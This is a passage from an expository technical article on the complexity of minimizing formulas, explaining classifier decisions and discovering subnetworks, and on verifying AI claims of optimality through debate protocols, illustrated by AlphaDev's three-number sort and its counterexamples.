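One such feature is the number of variables under "for all". Replacing a "for all" with an AND of its two cases at most doubles the formula, so removing k of them this way makes it at most 2ᵏ times as large. In exact synthesis these variables are the inputs of the target function, and expanding them all leads back to an encoding with one copy of the constraints for each row of the truth table.

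Even a problem with many variables can be easier if the variables interact in a simple way. For a statement "there is an x such that for all y, φ(x, y)", where φ is a DNF, one can draw a graph that connects each y-variable to the terms that contain it. If this graph is close to a tree, one SAT instance is enough, because its clauses can encode a step-by-step check along the tree. A tree-like graph for the x-variables doesn't help, because one can give each x-variable a copy under "for all" and use the copies in φ instead. The x-variables then have a trivial graph, but the problem is as hard as before.

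Asking for only a small reduction doesn't seem to help either. Deciding whether one can remove k literals from a DNF without changing its function is as hard as Shortest Implicant Core with a small k, and nobody knows such a translation for that problem.

A small answer does help. To decide whether a DNF φ has an equivalent DNF of size k, de Haan and Szeider need only log₂ k calls to a SAT solver, rounded up, plus one:

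1. *Find the relevant variables*, those on which the output depends. A binary search determines whether there are more than k. If so, the answer is "no".
2. *Test all candidates at once.* Otherwise, list every DNF of size k on the relevant variables. For each one, write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the candidate differs from φ, using fresh variables each time. The AND of these formulas goes to the solver as a single instance.

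If the instance is satisfiable, the answer is "no", and the solver's solution contains, for each candidate, an assignment on which that candidate differs from φ. In general, this list of assignments is far too long to serve as a certificate. Here its length depends only on the number k of relevant variables and not on the size of φ, but it grows quickly. There are about 1.6 million ways to write a candidate for k = 5, and about 5 × 10¹⁵ for k = 10.

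## What follows for claims that an AI's output is optimal?

An AI system may claim that an explanation, formula or program it presents is as small as possible. Researchers have used the theorems on implicants and formulas to determine how hard it is to settle such claims about explanations of classifiers. The connection to these theorems is looser for programs, but the claims involve the same quantifiers.

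### Explaining one decision

Suppose that a formula ψ decides from an applicant's yes-or-no features whether to accept an application. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Jaakkola and colleagues distinguish two ways to explain ψ. A global explanation is a smallest formula equivalent to ψ. This use of minimization led Jaakkola to MEE. A local explanation of a single input that ψ accepts is a smallest formula χ that is true on that input and implies ψ.

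The same definition works outside logic. The polynomial x⁵ − 2x⁴ − x³ − 5x² − 2x − 3 is positive at x = 4, and "x − 3 is positive" explains why. This condition holds at 4, and whenever it holds the polynomial is positive, because the other two factors, x² + 1 and x² + x + 1, are always positive.

A local explanation can have any form, but at least one of the shortest is an AND of the input's own literals. If χ is a shortest explanation, fixing its variables to their values in the input makes χ true, so ψ is true whatever values the other variables take. The AND of the fixed literals is therefore also an explanation, and it is no longer than χ because it contains each of χ's variables only once. Finding a shortest local explanation thus amounts to finding a shortest implicant made up of the input's literals, as in Shortest Implicant Core.

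Jaakkola and colleagues proved that deciding whether a local explanation of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and they extended the result to DNFs in the journal version. Their proof uses pairs of variables like those in the section on DNFs, and the input to be explained makes every variable true.

The difficulty of explaining an answer depends on which answer it is. If the classifier is a CNF, explaining an acceptance is only NP-complete. A set of literals guarantees acceptance exactly when it makes some literal true in every clause (apart from clauses that are always true), and this is easy to check. Explaining a rejection is coNP-hard, because the chosen literals must make the clauses jointly unsatisfiable. Insurers, for example, usually have to explain only rejections.

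The difference also appeared in experiments on dominating sets, which are sets of vertices where every vertex outside the set has a neighbor in it. The program could explain why a set is dominating in planar graphs with 100 to 550 vertices, but it could only handle graphs with 10 to 50 vertices when explaining why a set is not dominating.

Neural networks are harder to explain than simpler classifiers. The table gives results from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. A set of features is sufficient for a decision if their values determine the output regardless of the other features' values.

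| Classifier | Is this set sufficient? | Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? |
|---|---|---|
| perceptron (compares a weighted sum with a threshold) | in P | in P |
| decision diagram that tests no feature twice on a path | in P | NP-complete |
| neural network with several layers | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A smallest sufficient set is easy to find for a perceptron because changing a feature to its worst value moves the weighted sum by a fixed amount, whatever the other features are. Such a set consists of the features that could move the sum most.

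For neural networks, the difficulty of finding a smallest explanation also depends on what happens to the omitted features. According to *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025), the problem is NP-complete if those features take fixed baseline values and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if they can take any values. If the output only has to stay the same with high probability, the problem is hard for NP with a PP oracle. Tolerating exceptions doesn't make the problem easier, because checking an explanation then requires counting them.

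Practical tools often settle for explanations that fail if any feature is dropped. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) describes how they use SAT solvers to find them. Such an explanation may not be the smallest. If a classifier computes a ∨ (b ∧ c) and all three features are true, both {a} and {b, c} qualify. For neural networks, Marques-Silva sees no observable progress on such explanations since the first experiments in 2019. Researchers have turned instead to explanations that hold only near the given input.

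### Explaining a network by its parts

Interpretability researchers look for small parts of a neural network that produce some behavior on their own. They call these parts circuits, though "subnetworks" is harder to confuse with logic circuits.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the problem of deciding whether a network has a subnetwork of at most u neurons that reproduces its output on its own. If the subnetwork only has to match the network on one given input, a proposed answer can be checked by running it on that input, and the problem is NP-complete. If it has to match on every input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this difference partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a subnetwork matches the full network in tests but not elsewhere.

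One common method removes a component whenever the behavior changes little without it. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find a smallest subnetwork in every case. Adolfi and colleagues think it does well at finding quasi-minimal ones, which contain at least one component whose removal breaks the behavior.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four strengths of minimality. In its toy example, an XOR combines the outputs of six components: v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ output x₁, v₄ and v₅ output x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. The XOR of all six is x₂.

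| Guarantee | What breaks the behavior | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing one particular component | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| locally minimal | removing any one component | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| subset-minimal | removing any one or more components | v₂, v₄ |
| cardinally minimal | choosing any smaller set from the whole network | v₁ |

A developer could call any of these subnetworks minimal, although they have five, three, two and one components. The weaker guarantees take less computation. In a network with N components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal subnetwork with about log N checks of the behavior, while the algorithm for local minimality may need about N² checks.

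Each check can be unreliable if it uses only sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues therefore feed the same input to the network and the subnetwork and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs over a whole region of inputs. A miter compares two logic circuits in the same way. On small vision models, the verifier certified the subnetworks this method found. Subnetworks that had passed only a sampling test failed under arbitrarily small changes to the input.

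### A challenge and a reply

Now suppose that an AI system outputs a program P with the claim that no shorter program does the same job. Fix the length of the inputs and a limit on running time, since without such limits no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs agree. Two parties could then dispute the claim as follows:

1. The challenger names a program Q that is shorter than P.
2. The defender names an input v.
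3. The judge runs P and Q on v. If the outputs differ, the defender wins. Otherwise the challenger wins.

If P is minimal, every shorter Q differs from it somewhere, so the defender always has a winning reply. If P is not minimal, the challenger can name an equivalent Q, and no reply works. The claim is therefore true exactly when

for every shorter Q there is a v such that P(v) ≠ Q(v),

which is the pattern of Π₂ᵖ. If "the job" is a separate specification that the judge can test on any one input, the challenger may instead name an input on which P is wrong. This adds no further quantifier.

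The judge's work is easy, but the honest party's may not be:

| The claim is | Honest party | What this party must find | Help that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | defender | an input on which P and Q differ | an NP oracle |
| false | challenger | a shorter program equivalent to P | a Σ₂ᵖ oracle |

Even the defender's task can be infeasible. Suppose P outputs "yes" if a cryptographic hash of its input equals a fixed value c, and "no" otherwise. A challenger offers the much shorter program that always outputs "no". If some input hashes to c, the two programs are not equivalent, but to show this the defender has to find such an input, and good hash functions are designed to prevent that.

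So one exchange may not settle whether P is optimal. If the defender wins, that rules out only this Q. If the challenger wins, Q may be equivalent to P, or the defender may have missed an input on which they differ. A challenger can remove this doubt by adding a proof of equivalence, such as a SAT solver's log, when one of manageable length exists. The counterexample loop in the previous section repeats the exchange, with a SAT solver in both roles, until no candidate is left.

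The connection between such exchanges and the polynomial hierarchy is well known in research on AI oversight. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. With a polynomial-time judge, a single answer covers NP, an answer followed by one rebuttal covers Σ₂ᵖ, more rounds reach higher levels, and polynomially many rounds cover all of PSPACE. In the dispute about P, the challenger moves first, which gives Π₂ᵖ instead of Σ₂ᵖ.

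These results assume perfect play. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) models a debate as a fixed number of rounds between two provers, after which a verifier judges their messages. As *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains, "doubly efficient" means the provers need only polynomial time and the verifier far less work than the computation in dispute. Minimality doesn't fit this model in general. If polynomial-time provers could always play perfectly, letting them play against each other would decide in polynomial time whether a program is minimal. P would then equal NP, because formulas are a simple kind of program and deciding whether a formula is minimal is coNP-hard.

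A doubly efficient debate could still help check the narrower claim that a particular search for shorter programs finished without finding one. If the search was feasible, both provers can repeat it, and the verifier only has to check the steps they disagree on.

The judge may not have to run the programs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if a problem can be decided by debate, some debate decides it with the judge reading only about log n bits of the transcript, where n is the input length. For instance, if P and Q are circuits, the defender can write down the value of every gate, and the challenger can point to one gate whose value is wrong. The judge then reads only the values of that gate and its inputs.

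When "the same job" has no formal definition, a person has to judge whether two outputs are equally good. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) treats human judgment as an oracle and looks for protocols that consult it rarely.

### The case of the three-number sort

In June 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced AlphaDev, an AI system that used reinforcement learning to find faster sorting routines. Its routine for three numbers had 17 machine instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark. The accompanying article in Nature claimed that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort3". The evidence was a brute-force search over roughly 10³² programs, which took more than three days even with pruning.

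*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents two routines shorter than AlphaDev's. The first has 14 instructions. It puts the first two numbers in order, and if the third is smaller than the larger of them, it swaps the third with the larger and repeats. Because of this loop, it can execute up to 20 instructions in one run.

The AlphaDev team may have meant only programs without jumps, as Neri acknowledges. The second routine has 15 instructions and no jumps. It turns the results of three comparisons into an index and uses a small table to look up each number's final position.

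But this second counterexample sorts some signed integers incorrectly. It reads the results of its comparisons from the processor's carry flag, which treats numbers as unsigned, so −1 counts as 4,294,967,295. Given (−1, 0, 1), the code as printed returns (0, 1, −1), so this input would be a winning reply for the defender in the exchange described above. The 14-instruction routine compares signed numbers correctly, so it does refute the claim as worded. Neri's challenge fails for signed integers and programs without jumps.

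Three 32-bit integers can take 2⁹⁶ combinations of values, or about 8 × 10²⁸, which is too many to test. But many sorting programs only compare numbers and move them around, so their behavior depends only on the order of their inputs. Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, and Neri's speed test uses one case for each. For programs built entirely from minimum and maximum operations, it is enough to test the eight inputs made of zeros and ones.

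These shortcuts are valid only if the program has the assumed structure. The 15-instruction routine sorts all 13 patterns correctly when the numbers are 0, 1 and 2. It fails on negative numbers because its comparisons don't follow their usual order.

With so few test cases, checking a proposed routine takes almost no time, so all the difficulty is in the search. AlphaDev's developers reported 10³² possible programs, which suggests that their search allowed about 100 choices for each of 16 instructions (100¹⁶ = 10³²). The processor offers far more combinations of operations and operands. Neri's second routine uses add-with-carry, subtract-with-borrow and a stored table, which a search with a short list of instructions could easily leave out, and an exhaustive search proves a routine minimal only among the programs it covers.

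In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack later used a more efficient search to list all correct jump-free routines for sorting three numbers, then selected the fastest. The search ran on an ordinary laptop in about a hundredth of AlphaDev's time. Their list, too, depends on which instructions they allowed.

AlphaDev's routine was the shortest but not the fastest. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version, which two compilers turned into 18 instructions. In Neri's measurements, AlphaDev's routine took 6% to 29% longer than this version. Claims about speed apply to particular processors and compilers, and only measurements can support them.

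### How far the analogy goes

The dispute about P has the form of a Π₂ᵖ problem, but this alone doesn't make it as hard as the hardest problems in Π₂ᵖ. The completeness theorems for formulas apply to claims with an explicit bound k, not to whether a given formula is minimal, and they don't cover circuits. A routine that sorts three numbers is also a single finite case, and completeness theorems don't apply to single finite cases.

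A more general objection is that hardness concerns the worst case. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even a "superhuman" AI is unlikely to solve worst-case instances of NP-hard problems, and that research on oversight should therefore focus on what AI systems can learn. On this view, the problems an AI system solves have structure that makes them easier, and the same structure may help a checker.

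If an AI system establishes that its output is minimal, by a sound method and in a feasible number of steps, then a record of those steps is a proof of feasible length that others can check. So if a true claim of minimality has no proof of feasible length, the system can't have established it this way. It may still be right, because a trained system can guess well without having a proof. In that case, the main evidence is how often its earlier claims held up when someone was able to check them.

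For the three-number sort, such a record would have shown which instructions the search left out.

Nobody has shown that the structure found in practice usually helps enough. Adolfi and colleagues consider the possibility that trained networks are organized so that small subnetworks are easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it.

Some minimality claims come with checkable evidence. A computer search proved that a sorting network, which makes a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps, needs at least 35 of them to sort 11 numbers, and a formally verified program can check the certificates from that search. The thesis proposal *SAT Encodings* (Subercaseaux, 2026) sets the goal of a program that takes any Boolean function of eight variables and returns a CNF encoding with the fewest clauses, with a checkable proof that it is correct and minimal. The encoding may use auxiliary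 variables, which act like the guess bits of a nondeterministic circuit, so the problem has the Σ₂ᵖ form even though the input is a full truth table.

Users often don't need the optimum. Someone who wants a shorter sorting routine only needs to know that the new one has 17 instructions instead of 18 and sorts correctly. Checking correctness was easy here and is often feasible for larger designs. Whether 16 instructions would be enough matters only to someone deciding whether to keep looking. Showing that a design is close to the optimum can also be hard, however, since approximating the minimum size of a DNF even roughly is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

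Tests on samples are the most common substitute for proof, and they can give a wrong minimum. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, examined a classifier that reads a handwritten digit as 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 distinct test images, 11 blocks were enough to determine every prediction, and no smaller number was enough. Over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs, the minimum is 15. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas found a pair of inputs showing that it can't be left out.

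Many of the 4.3 billion inputs look nothing like a digit, so 11 blocks may be the right answer if one only cares about inputs like the test images. But then the claim should name the inputs it covers, and a user who later feeds the classifier other images can't rely on the claim.

The claim about all inputs is easy to support. When every combination of values is possible, a block is needed if and only if changing it alone can change the prediction, so there is only one smallest set. It takes only 15 pairs of inputs to prove that 15 blocks are necessary. Deciding whether the last block is unnecessary is coNP-complete for classifiers given as circuits, but this classifier is a decision tree, so an auditor can compare its leaves instead of checking every input. If some combinations of values are impossible, there may be several smallest sets, and deciding whether there is a sufficient set of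 at most a given size is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when circuits describe the system and its permitted inputs.
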